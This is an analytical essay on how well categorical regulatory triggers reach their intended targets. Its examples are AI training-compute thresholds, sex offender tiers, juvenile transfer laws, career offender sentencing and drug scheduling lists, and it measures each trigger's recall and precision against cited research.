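# Categorical triggers in regulation: whether compute thresholds and capability lists reach the AI models they are meant for

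## What a categorical trigger is and how to measure its errors

A categorical trigger is a test, written into a rule, that decides which cases get stricter treatment. Most are deliberately crude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, gives several examples from outside computing. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and makers of products for children of 12 and under must keep lead below 100 parts per million. Legislators have since adopted such triggers for AI, usually based on training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

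California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose additional safety duties on developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. In December 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures suggesting that this threshold can miss frontier models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic says better methods now get so much more capability from each operation that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run above 10^26.

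Whether this is a defect in the two laws depends on which models the legislators meant to cover, and that cannot be determined from the number alone. The trigger here is the 10^26 test, and the regime is the set of duties that apply to a model once it meets the test. The target class is the set of models the legislators wanted under those duties, whether or not the test catches them. Presumably they had in mind models able to help cause a disaster. Training compute is a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for that ability.

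A proxy can make two kinds of error. It is under-inclusive when it misses something in the target class, as it would with a highly capable model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. It is over-inclusive when it catches something outside that class, as it would with a huge but mediocre model from an inefficient developer. Both errors are separate from the quality of the duties that the trigger imposes. Strict and sensible duties have no effect on a model that never falls under them, and even a perfectly accurate trigger achieves little if the duties lack substance.

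### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a list, such as a schedule of controlled drugs or a statute's list of serious offences. Applying it requires no measurement, only checking whether the case matches an entry. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover a new drug until somebody adds that drug.

A numerical threshold compares a quantity with a stated value. Compute thresholds and the limit on lead in toys are examples. Bommasani and colleagues point out that such thresholds have a basic awkwardness, because most risks vary continuously but a threshold sorts them into two groups. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly riskier than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, yet only the first meets a trigger set at 10^26.

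Company size is also a numerical threshold, but it measures the regulated company rather than what it makes. The US workplace safety regulator partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, on the reasonable view that tiny firms lack the staff for paperwork. A size test suits AI less well. Bommasani and colleagues note that small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build very influential models, while a size test would cover giant firms from other industries that are only trying AI out.

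A capability test (or capability threshold) is met when someone judges that a model can do a specified dangerous task, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. This comes much closer to what people worry about, but somebody has to design, run and defend the evaluation, and nobody can run it until the model exists.

Designation means that an authority decides to place a named case under the regime, whether or not it meets a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act has a version of this alongside its compute threshold. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that the threshold missed.

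Many real triggers mix these kinds. The US Clean Air Act uses a list to determine which emissions threshold applies. Plants in a listed category, such as chemical plants, need a permit if they emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and other plants need one if they emit 250 tons. The choice of quantity matters at least as much as the choice of number. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the purpose of the rule. They suggest head count or revenue if the aim is to spare start-ups, test results if the aim is to prevent misuse, and the number of users if the worry is that much of society depends on a product. The EU's Digital Services Act takes the last approach, applying extra scrutiny to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

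### Why lawmakers use categories at all

Instead of using a categorical trigger, a legislature could require special care from anyone who trains an unreasonably dangerous model, and leave a court to decide afterwards which models those were. Lawyers call that kind of command a standard, and a command like the 10^26 test a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the distinction in economic terms, based on whether the law gets its content before or after people act. Rules are more expensive to create because the lawmaker has to work out once, in advance, what conduct is acceptable. Standards are more expensive to use because everyone who wants to comply has to work that out, and then the adjudicator has to do it again.

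Rules therefore pay off when the same question comes up often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a decent rule costs $1 million to write and $100 to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper in total at the 91st case. This partly explains why tax codes are full of numbers. The argument for numbers is weaker in frontier AI law, where there may be only a handful of cases a year and a regulator could examine each one.

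Kaplow's second argument, though, holds up better when cases are few. People are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily work out how it applies to what they are planning. A developer can estimate its training compute while it is still budgeting for the run. Under a standard, it would have to guess how a court would rule some years later, after the technology has changed.

Kaplow argues that when a law gets its content is a separate choice from how simple that content is, so a rule's category need not fit its target badly. "Drive no faster than 55" fits badly because it ignores fog, traffic and the driver's skill. A rule that varied the limit with each of these would fit much better. Conversely, a judge who applies a "reasonable speed" standard by asking only how fast the car was going will make the same mistakes as a judge applying the 55 limit. Legislators can therefore get a better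 fit by writing more complicated rules, if they are willing to pay for drafting them and if the people who have to follow them can still understand them.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer approaches the subject from philosophy and is less hopeful that drafting can cure the misfit. For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that officials follow even when it is plainly wrong about the case in front of them. He gives the example of a restaurant that bars dogs because they bother the diners. The ban keeps out a calm dog that would have bothered no one, but does nothing about a screaming toddler. The manager could let the calm dog in, but a manager who makes an exception every time the ban fails to serve its purpose is no longer applying a ban, only removing whatever annoys people. On this view, having a rule at all means accepting some over-inclusion and some under-inclusion.

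In exchange for accepting some results that are plainly wrong, the legislature gets predictability and decisions that are hard to bend. An official who is not allowed to make an exception for a sympathetic case is also not allowed to make one for a friend or a company with good lobbyists. Officials who judge case by case also make mistakes, and theirs are harder to spot because there is no fixed line to check them against. A fair comparison is therefore between the rule's errors and those of the officials who would actually replace it, given their budgets and susceptibility to pressure. Which errors are worse will vary by field, and finding out requires counting them.

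### Recall, precision and expected cost

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 50 belong to the target class. A trigger catches 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

Recall is the share of the target class that the trigger catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of caught cases that belong to the target class, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Although the trigger catches most of the target class and only one in ten cases outside it, about seven in ten of the cases under the stricter regime do not belong to the target class.

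Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such situations. This trigger sorts 895 of the 1,000 cases correctly (89.5%), but a trigger that caught nothing would sort 95% correctly.

The low precision comes mostly from the rarity of the target class. Write p for the share of all cases that belong to the target class, r for recall, and f for the share of outsiders that the trigger wrongly catches. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

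With r fixed at 80% and f at 10%, precision falls steeply as the target class shrinks:

| Target cases per 1,000 | Rightly caught | Wrongly caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The trigger separates the two groups equally well in every row, but some rows have more outsiders for it to catch wrongly. To reach 80% precision in the original example, it could wrongly catch only 10 of the 950 outsiders, about 1%, and very few easily observed features separate the groups that well. Lawmakers tend to write strict regimes for rare and frightening things, so we should expect low precision by default.

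Low precision may be perfectly acceptable, depending on what each kind of error costs:

expected cost = misses × cost of a miss + false catches × cost of a false catch.

The example has 10 misses and 95 false catches. If a false catch has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 5, the weighted total is 145. If a miss has a weight of 100, the total is 1,095. These totals are useful when compared with those of two simpler policies, regulating nobody (50 misses) and regulating everybody (950 false catches). The trigger does better than both when a miss counts for between about 2.4 and 85.5 times as much as a false catch. Below that range, regulating nobody gives a lower total, and above it the legislature would do better to drop the test and regulate everyone.

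People who write AI rules do run into that upper limit. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of computing power should count towards a cap on making AI more capable. They consider a false positive much more acceptable than a false negative, and they note that the simplest category, all work by AI companies, would meet every requirement they set for a definition. They still narrow it, because a narrower category lets companies use their remaining computing power for safety and leaves room for outside access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. In the formula, losing these benefits is the harm from false catches, and it is large enough to rule out the blanket category.

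A lot of the argument about where to put a threshold seems to be disagreement about how bad it is to miss a model compared with covering one unnecessarily. Someone who thinks one missed model could kill millions will want a very low threshold, and evidence about precision is unlikely to change that, while someone who thinks the most likely harm is a year of wasted compliance work will want a high threshold or none. It would help if both sides stated the ratio they have in mind, even roughly.

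### When moving the line does not help

Lowering the threshold seems an easy way to reduce under-inclusion. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers instead of 10^26. A lower threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. This tradeoff works tolerably well as long as the more dangerous cases mostly rank higher on the proxy.

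Sometimes a proxy does not track what it is meant to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI laboratories adopt common limits on pretraining loss, among other measures. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training, and a lower figure is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit (Kaplan, 2026). The relevant drawback here is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which can greatly increase what a model can do.

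The figures 机器之心 takes from Kaplan's article include four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The model o3 has a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

Suppose the target class is every model scoring above 140, namely o1 and o3. A limit that catches models with a loss below 0.89 catches only GPT-4.5, so recall and precision are both zero. A limit at 0.903 catches GPT-4.5 and o3, and both measures are 50%. A limit at 0.905 catches all four models, which raises recall to 100% but leaves precision at 50%. Any limit that catches o1 or o3 also catches GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either. Only a different proxy, or a second test alongside the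 first, can fix that. Four models are a tiny sample, but they are enough to show that a threshold that is too high needs a different remedy from one that measures the wrong thing.

### Why real recall is so hard to find out

The arithmetic above assumes that we know which 50 cases belong to the target class, but legislators seldom write that down. Bommasani and colleagues observe that policymakers have used training compute as a proxy for some combination of greater capability, greater risk of misuse and greater harm downstream. These three target classes overlap only in part. A model of middling capability that half the country's hospitals rely on belongs to the third class and perhaps not to the first. A compute threshold could have excellent recall for one class and poor recall for another, so two people who disagree about whether it works may both be right if they have different classes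 in mind.

Even if the target class is clear, anyone checking the trigger against the harm that cases later do will have lopsided records. Duties to report incidents are often part of the stricter regime, so the owners of cases that the trigger missed need not report anything. Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting of adverse events, such as reactions to vaccines, is mandatory. An absence of recorded harm below the line is therefore weak evidence that the line is in the right place.

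Judging a trigger by outcomes also distorts the record of the models it catches. If a developer finds a serious danger in its model because the regime required it to look, and then fixes the problem, no harm occurs and the model is scored as a false catch. The trigger will therefore seem less precise as the regime prevents more harm.

Direct inspection avoids this problem, but it takes much less work to measure precision than recall. In the 1,000-case example, an inspector can establish precision by examining the 135 caught cases, but establishing recall means looking for 10 missed cases among the other 865. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about one missed case on average, and none about 29% of the time. An agency that found none might conclude that its trigger was catching everything. Few agencies have the legal power to inspect cases outside their regime, which may be why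 critics of over-inclusion can so often point to actual victims while critics of under-inclusion have to argue from hypotheticals.

### The right category without the treatment

A case can also meet the trigger and belong to the target class, yet go untreated because nobody applies the regime to it. A better definition won't fix this, although the result looks like under-inclusion because a dangerous case carries on without extra duties.

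The confusion is worst where companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that left this decision to the regulated firms, and warn of widespread "null compliance" under such an arrangement. When a firm files nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it fell outside the trigger, misread it, or met it and kept quiet. This is a reason to prefer quantities that someone other than the firm can check. Training compute is moderately good in this respect, since data centre operators may be able to verify it.

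Before anyone rewrites a definition, it helps to know whether more target cases are missed because of errors in the trigger or because of weak enforcement. Suppose that in the 1,000-case example the authority applies the regime to only half of the cases that the trigger catches. Then about 20 of the 50 target cases receive the stricter treatment, so effective coverage is 40% even though the trigger's recall is 80%. A flawless trigger with the same enforcement would raise the number of target cases treated to 25, while full enforcement of the existing trigger would raise it to 40. If the legislature instead lowers the line to catch more cases without giving the authority more staff, the share of caught cases that get real attention will probably fall, and coverage of the target class could fall too.

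## Offence categories and the people they place in stricter regimes

Criminal justice offers unusually good evidence on whether a category picks out the right cases, because police and courts keep records about people for years after sorting them. Several American laws use an offence on a person's record, or one they are currently charged with, as a proxy for how dangerous they are. Researchers have followed the people these laws place in the stricter group and counted how many were arrested again.

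### Sex offender tiers

The Adam Walsh Act of 2006 set national standards for US states' sex offender registers. It sorts people into three tiers, mainly by their offence and the victim's age. People in higher tiers must report to the authorities more often and stay on the register longer. Congress did not base the tiers on evidence about who reoffends.

Zgoba, Miner and colleagues (2012), in *A Multi-State Recidivism Study Using Static-99R and Static-2002 Risk Scores*, checked them against the records of 1,789 adults who had left prison in Florida, Minnesota, New Jersey and South Carolina, mostly between 1990 and 2004. The tiers did not exist at the time, so the researchers worked out from statutes and case files where each person would have been placed. They counted any new arrest for a sexual crime as reoffending. On that measure 5.1% reoffended within five years and 10.3% within ten.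 Tier 1 hardly appears in the sample because it covers minor offences that seldom lead to state prison. The ten-year results for the other two tiers were:

| State | Reoffended, Tier 2 | Reoffended, Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 23 of 95 (24.2%) | 10 of 145 (6.9%) |
| Minnesota | 7 of 60 (11.7%) | 42 of 350 (12.0%) |
| New Jersey | 0 of 5 (0%) | 19 of 213 (8.9%) |
| South Carolina | 16 of 180 (8.9%) | 18 of 272 (6.6%) |
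| All four | 46 of 340 (13.5%) | 89 of 980 (9.1%) |

If the trigger is placement in Tier 3 and the target class is everyone who went on to reoffend, recall is 89 out of 135, or 66%. Tier 3 holds 74% of the people in the table, so choosing the same number of people at random would probably have caught more of the reoffenders. Precision is 9%, slightly below the 10% from putting everybody in Tier 3.

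Florida accounts for nearly all of the reversal, and its figures rest on only 33 reoffenders. In the other three states combined, 9.4% of people in Tier 2 and 9.5% of those in Tier 3 reoffended. The cautious reading is that the tiers were misleading about reoffending in Florida and uninformative in the other three states.

Some of this may have causes other than flaws in the tiers. Tier 3 offenders may have served longer sentences and come out older, and the odds of reoffending within ten years fell by about 2.4% for each extra year of age at release. They may also have had closer supervision on parole, which Zgoba and colleagues could not measure for most of the sample. The study left out people whom the states had confined in secure treatment centres after prison, who are probably at high risk of reoffending, and many sexual crimes never lead to an arrest. These gaps could hide a modest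 link between tier and danger. They are less likely to hide a strong one, especially since an earlier New York study by Freeman and Sandler also found more reoffending in the lower tiers. The simplest explanation is that the Act sorts people by how serious their past crime was, which is different from how likely they are to commit another.

The researchers compared the tiers with actuarial risk scores, which add up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. Such scores are usually judged by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect score. Too many files lacked the details needed for the standard scores, so the team built a cruder one from four items: earlier sexual offences, contact with the juvenile justice system, non-sexual violence and age at release. It reached 0.59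 over ten years. For the 580 people with complete records, the figure for Static-2002R, a full standard score, was 0.64. The pooled figures in the table give about 0.45 for the tiers.

The scores predicted reoffending better than the tiers did, but still poorly. Of the quarter of people who scored highest on the cruder scale, 14.4% reoffended within ten years, compared with 5.9% of the lowest quarter. A regime that covered only the top quarter would have missed about 60% of the reoffenders, and six in seven of the people it covered would have had no new arrest for a sexual crime.

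The states' own classifications also predicted reoffending better than the federal tiers. Over ten years, 17.9% of the people in the states' top groups reoffended, against 11.5% of the rest, although this gap on its own narrowly missed statistical significance. Zgoba and colleagues attribute the better prediction to risk assessment, which Minnesota and New Jersey used to assign people to groups. But Florida assigned people to its top group, "sexual predators", by the degree and number of their felony convictions, which is also a form of offence category. The comparison is therefore only partly between offence categories and individual assessment.

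### Juveniles sent straight to adult court

Before 1996, Pennsylvania tried under-18s in juvenile court unless the charge was murder or a juvenile court judge "waived" the case to adult court after a hearing. In March 1996, Act 33 excluded a much larger group from juvenile court. It covered anyone aged 15 or over who was charged with a listed violent crime, if they had allegedly used a deadly weapon or already had a juvenile court finding for a listed crime. An adult court judge could still move the case to juvenile court.

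In *Juvenile Transfers to Criminal Court in the 1990's*, Snyder, Sickmund and Poe-Yamagata (2000) followed all 473 cases that the law excluded from juvenile court between March and December 1996 in three counties, including those containing Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. When they stopped collecting data in January 1998, 12% of the cases were still open. Out of every 100 cases, magistrates dismissed 19 at the first hearing, and 31 went back to juvenile court, nearly all by order of an adult court judge. Of the 50 that stayed in adult court, 17 ended in dismissal and 10 remained open. Only about 23 of every 100 excluded cases had led to an adult conviction.

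Meanwhile, waivers by juvenile court judges in the same counties fell by 120, from 277 in 1995 to 157 in 1996. The researchers estimated that about 135 of the 473 excluded youths would have an adult conviction once every case closed. They inferred that adult courts had kept roughly the youths whom juvenile judges would have sent them anyway. The similar totals don't prove that these were the same individuals, and the study covers a single transitional year. Still, the inference fits the youths' backgrounds. Of the excluded youths, 53% had no earlier finding against them in juvenile court, compared with 7% of a comparison group of 210 youths whom judges in these counties had waived for the same offences in 1994. Only 28% of the excluded youths had spent time in a residential facility on a juvenile court's order, compared with 68% of the waived youths.

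If the target class is the youths whom adult courts would keep and convict after individual review, the list had a precision of about 29%. This test is slightly harsh, since some cases must have been dismissed because the evidence was too weak for any court. The false positives still caused problems. Snyder and colleagues report longer delays for cases that returned to the juvenile system, and more work for adult courts and local jails. The median bail for excluded youths was $10,000. Yet if a juvenile court would have held serious offenders for at least a year, at most 61 of the 473 youths received a longer sentence than they would have received there.

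It is hard to study whether adult court makes the people it keeps less likely to reoffend, because judges tend to transfer the worst cases. Jeffrey Fagan got around this by comparing 15- and 16-year-olds charged with robbery or burglary in 1981 and 1982 in similar counties of New York and New Jersey. New York treated 16-year-olds as adults and since 1978 had excluded 14- and 15-year-olds facing any of 15 charges from juvenile court, while New Jersey kept such cases in juvenile court. *The Community Guide*, a series of US public health reviews, gives the sample size as 800. According to Snyder and colleagues' summary, youths charged with robbery were less likely to be rearrested if they had gone through juvenile court, but the court made no difference for those charged with burglary.

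In Florida, Donna Bishop and colleagues matched nearly 3,000 youths transferred to adult court with similar youths who had stayed in juvenile court. After a year, more of the transferred youths had been rearrested. After nearly six years, equal shares of both groups had been rearrested, although in the transferred group the rearrests came sooner and were more frequent. Youths with felony property charges were an exception and did better after transfer. *The Recidivism of Violent Youths in Juvenile and Adult Court* looked at 494 violent youths in Pennsylvania, 79 of whom judges had waived to adult court. It found that those 79 reoffended more, even after a statistical correction for how judges select cases.

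In 1994 Washington State's legislature made adult court automatic for 16- and 17-year-olds facing certain violent felony charges, which allows a test of an offence list itself. Drake (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Declining Juvenile Court Jurisdiction of Youth*, compared youths who went to adult court under that law with youths from earlier years who would have met its terms, and found more reoffending in the first group. No judge chose who went into which group, which is a great strength of the design, but crime and policing may also have changed between the two periods. The state changed its courts' jurisdiction again starting in 2018, and WSIPP's final evaluation in *Changes to Washington State's Juvenile Court and Juvenile Rehabilitation Jurisdiction* is not due until December 2031.

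Not all the evidence agrees. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates criminal justice programmes, describes the results of two Pennsylvania studies as inconsistent. Adult court seems unlikely to reduce reoffending among the youths sent there, and may well increase it for those with violent charges.

### Career offenders

US federal sentencing guidelines classify adults as career offenders if their current crime is a violent or drug trafficking felony and they have at least two earlier convictions of either kind. Congress requires the guidelines to recommend a sentence at or near the legal maximum for career offenders. The guidelines therefore place them all in the highest of six criminal history groups, and usually also raise the score for the seriousness of the current crime.

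The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2016) examined who career offenders were. They made up 3.4% of federal offenders sentenced in fiscal year 2014 but over 11% of federal prisoners, because their sentences were so long (147 months on average). The Commission took a random 20% sample of that year's career offenders and grouped them by whether their relevant offences were all drug trafficking, all violent, or a mixture. It grouped another 1,988 career offenders, released between 2004 and 2006, in a similar way, using earlier arrests instead of convictions, and followed them for eight years. The first three rows of the table describe the people sentenced in 2014, and the last three describe those released earlier.

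| | Drug trafficking only | Mixed | Violent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 26.7% | 60.6% | 12.7% |
| Average guideline minimum, months | 207 | 212 | 209 |
| Average sentence imposed, months | 134 | 145 | 179 |
| New arrest within eight years | 54.4% | 69.4% | 69.0% |
| Median months to first new arrest | 26 | 20 | 14 |
| Median age at release | 37 | 40 | 45 |

Among federal offenders outside the category, 48.7% had a new arrest over the same length of time. The drug-only group's rate was closer to theirs than to that of the violent career offenders, even though the drug-only group was the youngest and younger people generally reoffend more. Among people with a new arrest, the most common serious charge was drug trafficking for the drug-only group and robbery for the violent-only group.

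The U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded that drug-only career offenders were not meaningfully different from other federal drug traffickers, and asked Congress to limit the category to people with at least one current or earlier violent felony. The evidence for this change is decent, but its strength depends on what the category is for. If it is meant for people who will be arrested again for any reason, including the drug-only group isn't a glaring mistake, since more than half of them were. The rate for all career offenders was 66.2%, and removing the drug-only group would raise it only to about 69%. These arrests include alleged breaches of supervision, and the 48.7% rate covers all federal offenders, so it isn't an ideal benchmark for traffickers. If the category is meant for people likely to commit another violent crime, the case for removing the drug-only group is much stronger.

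The penalties make the misfit worse because the career offender rule ties the recommended sentence to the legal maximum for the current crime. The recommended sentence therefore rises most for drug traffickers, who can face life imprisonment, while the main federal robbery offence carries at most 20 years. The rule raised the average guideline minimum for the drug-only group from 131 months to 207, but judges gave them an average of 134 months.

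The Commission cannot remove this group by itself, because Congress named the drug offences in its instruction and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. LaBonte* that the Commission must follow such instructions. The Commission could still redefine a "crime of violence". An amendment of January 2016 removed the catch-all clause from the definition and left only a test based on the use of force and a list of named crimes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2016) gave the amendment an effective date of 1 August that year.

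A decade later, the U.S. Sentencing Commission was considering the category again. Its *2026 Career Offender Data Briefing* (2026) accompanied a proposed amendment and invited comments until 18 March. The Federal Public and Community Defenders, who represent poor defendants in federal court, used their *Comment on Career Offender and Circuit Conflicts* (2026) to call for a substantially narrower definition of a drug offence and limits on the definition of a violent one. Glod (2026), in *How to Fix USSC's Sentencing Guidelines for Career Offenders*, complained instead that the method judges use lets truly violent criminals escape the category.

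Both complaints can be right, since the category can be over-inclusive for drug traffickers and under-inclusive for violent offenders at the same time. Under the "categorical approach", a judge compares the wording of the statute behind an earlier conviction with the federal definition and ignores what the person did. If a state's assault law also covers some conduct without force, a conviction under it may not count, even if the assault was brutal. Courts must also rule on each statute separately. In the first half of 2026, appeals courts were still deciding whether Florida's aggravated assault and New York's attempted second-degree robbery qualified, according to a digest of cases by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026).

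The U.S. Sentencing Commission adopted seven amendments on 16 April 2026, on matters such as inflation, fentanyl and cases with multiple counts, according to the transcript of its *Public Meeting* (2026). None changed the career offender guideline, so it still covered people whose only convictions were for drug trafficking. Stewart Bishop's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (2026) reported that the Commission had declined to act on several more far-reaching proposals.

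### Who picks the charge

When an offence list determines which court hears a case, much of the discretion moves to whoever chooses the charge. Robbery and aggravated assault made up 94% of the excluded cases in Pennsylvania, and both cover a wide range of behaviour. A prosecutor who decides whether to charge a fight with a broken bottle as aggravated assault or something less also decides which court will hear the case. The list also gives the prosecutor bargaining power, since a teenager might well plead guilty to a lesser charge to stay out of adult court.

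A prosecutor's choice gets much less scrutiny than the judge's decision it replaces. In *Kent v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a juvenile whom a judge may waive to adult court is entitled to a lawyer, access to the social services file and written reasons for the decision. Snyder and colleagues point out that these protections don't apply where state law lets prosecutors file a case in either court, as 15 states did by the end of 1997. No judge reviews the choice, and some state appeals courts treat it as an ordinary charging decision. An exclusion list is formally different because the legislature picks the court, but the result still depends on which charge the prosecutor files.

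Prosecutors were already powerful under the older system, however. Judges approved 80% of their waiver requests in South Carolina between 1985 and 1994, and 76% in Utah between 1988 and 1995. These rates may be high partly because prosecutors did not file requests they expected to lose, in which case the prospect of review was restraining them. Either way, outcomes probably changed less than prosecutors' formal powers did.

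Federal prosecutors increasingly ask judges not to apply the full career offender penalty. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the share of career offenders sentenced within the recommended range fell from 43.3% to 27.5% between fiscal years 2005 and 2014, while the share who received a lower sentence with the government's support rose from 33.9% to 45.6%. Many of these reductions rewarded help with other investigations, but the share of career offenders who received government-supported reductions for other reasons rose from 5.6% to 21.0%. Their average reduction in 2014 was 40.3%. When the people who enforce a trigger ask for relief from it this often, it probably doesn't match their own idea of the target class. Their requests may well make individual sentences fairer, but they also make a career offender's sentence depend a good deal on the prosecutor, which a fixed category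 was supposed to prevent.

### What prediction leaves out

Most of this evidence measures how well categories predict arrests, but legislators have other aims, including giving offenders the punishment they deserve. A Senate committee explained the career offender instruction by saying that repeat violent offenders and repeat drug traffickers should serve substantial prison terms. Someone who thinks a third trafficking conviction deserves 17 years, whatever the person does afterwards, has no reason to change their mind because of the 54.4% figure. They would still have to explain why traffickers deserve nearly the same recommended minimum as robbers. Desert is a weaker defence of the Adam Walsh tiers, since the registers are meant to protect the public.

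Equal treatment is a better argument for offence categories in general. Two people who committed the same crime go into the same tier, whereas a risk score may put them in different tiers because of things they cannot change. The cruder scale that Zgoba and colleagues built subtracts one point for every ten years of age, so a 25-year-old scores three points more than a 55-year-old with an identical record. It also adds points for contact with the juvenile justice system, which depends partly on where police focused their attention. Many people would find it unfair to spend longer on a public register for such reasons, even if the score were accurate. The argument is weaker when officials can move people in and out of the category. In Pennsylvania, white youths made up 21% of the excluded cases that juvenile courts finished but 10% of those that stayed in adult court. That gap may reflect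 differences between the cases, but the offence list alone did not secure equal treatment.

Deterrence also needs a category that people can understand in advance. CrimeSolutions distinguishes two effects that supporters of transfer to adult court hope for: less reoffending by the youths transferred, and less crime by others who fear the same treatment. Studies of transferred youths can test only the first, because a teenager who leaves a knife at home because of Act 33 never appears in their samples. Comparisons of reoffending therefore can't show whether the law deterred other teenagers, though it is reasonable to doubt that many knew what it said or were much frightened by a threat that led to an adult conviction in about a quarter of cases.

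Replacing offence tiers with risk scores would also be difficult in practice, because existing records may not contain the information the scores require. Zgoba and colleagues tried to calculate the Static-99R, a widely used risk score, for all 1,789 people in their study. They could do so for only 709, mostly because prison files did not contain enough information about the victims. In South Carolina they had to abandon the score entirely. A state that replaced its tiers with such a score would first have to collect the missing information, and until it did, officials would have to guess or rely on the conviction.

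## Lists of drugs and biological agents, and what falls outside them

A list of banned drugs is easier to evade than a list of violent offences, because a manufacturer can sell a compound that nobody had made when the legislature wrote the list. The EU's drugs agency, the EUDA, tracks such compounds as "new psychoactive substances". According to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), the agency was monitoring 1,050 of them at the end of 2025, including 50 first detected in Europe that year.

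Raw counts are a poor guide to how much a list misses, though. Many of the 1,050 substances are now illegal, only about 400 were seized in 2024, and five made up almost 90% of the 55 tonnes that European authorities seized or recorded as imports. A list of those five would have covered most of the trade by weight but missed the most dangerous part of it, synthetic opioids. These accounted for only 35.5 kilograms, less than 0.1% of the total, but some of the newer ones can be hundreds of times more potent than heroin.

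### How a drug gets onto the list

US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Congress can add a drug by law, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) usually does it. The DEA gathers evidence about the drug and its abuse, and the health department evaluates that evidence and makes a recommendation. The DEA then publishes a proposal, takes comments, holds a hearing if necessary and issues a final rule. These steps protect people from a ban on something harmless or medically useful, but they also guarantee a delay, because most evidence of harm comes from people who have already taken the drug.

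The EU's procedure is similar. National laboratories report a new substance, the EUDA reviews what is known about it, and the European Commission decides whether to ask for a formal risk assessment. The Commission can propose controls only after that assessment. The later stages can be fairly quick. The EUDA's scientific committee assessed three synthetic stimulants in 2025, and the Commission adopted controls on them in January 2026.

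The early stages are harder to speed up. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths of people who had taken orphines, a new family of opioids. Most of the cases involved one called cychlorphine. According to EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026), the agency began reviewing cychlorphine and a related drug in spring 2026. Those reviews only help the Commission decide whether a formal assessment is needed.

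In the meantime, sellers can market a drug as legal and start selling replacements, as happened with HHC, a chemically modified relative of the active ingredient in cannabis. European laboratories first reported HHC in 2022, when shops were marketing it as a legal alternative to cannabis. International controls on it began in December 2025. By then the EUDA knew of 39 other drugs of the same general type, and at least two of them were already on sale as replacements. Individual countries can ban a drug sooner, so the three-year delay applies only to the international list.

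### Listing faster, and banning close relatives

One remedy is a faster procedure. The DEA can temporarily put a drug in Schedule I without the full evaluation if that is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. This helps with a drug that is already killing people, but somebody still has to identify the drug first, and the evidence the DEA skipped has to be gathered before the temporary order expires.

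Another repair is to cover drugs without listing them. Under the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, an unscheduled drug can still count as a Schedule I drug if it is "substantially similar" to one in Schedule I or II and the seller intends people to consume it. In Kaplow's terms, this adds a standard to a rule. The law covers such a compound as soon as someone makes it, but nobody knows for certain whether two compounds are similar enough until a court decides.

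That uncertainty raises the question of what a seller has to know to be guilty. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", a street name for certain synthetic stimulants, and a jury convicted him of distributing analogues. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower courts had required too little proof of knowledge. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) describes two ways to prove it. Prosecutors can show that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue. A chemist who understands a compound's structure and effects can therefore be guilty without having heard of the 1986 Act, but a shopkeeper who knew nothing about the chemistry and sincerely believed a supplier's assurance that the packets were legal may not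 be guilty.

JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) suggested that the ruling could make convictions harder. It probably does, at least for people far down the supply chain, but the alternative is to imprison people for selling something whose legal status they had no way to look up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the DEA considers control under the analogue law potentially less effective in practice than putting a drug on a schedule.

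### Banning a whole chemical family

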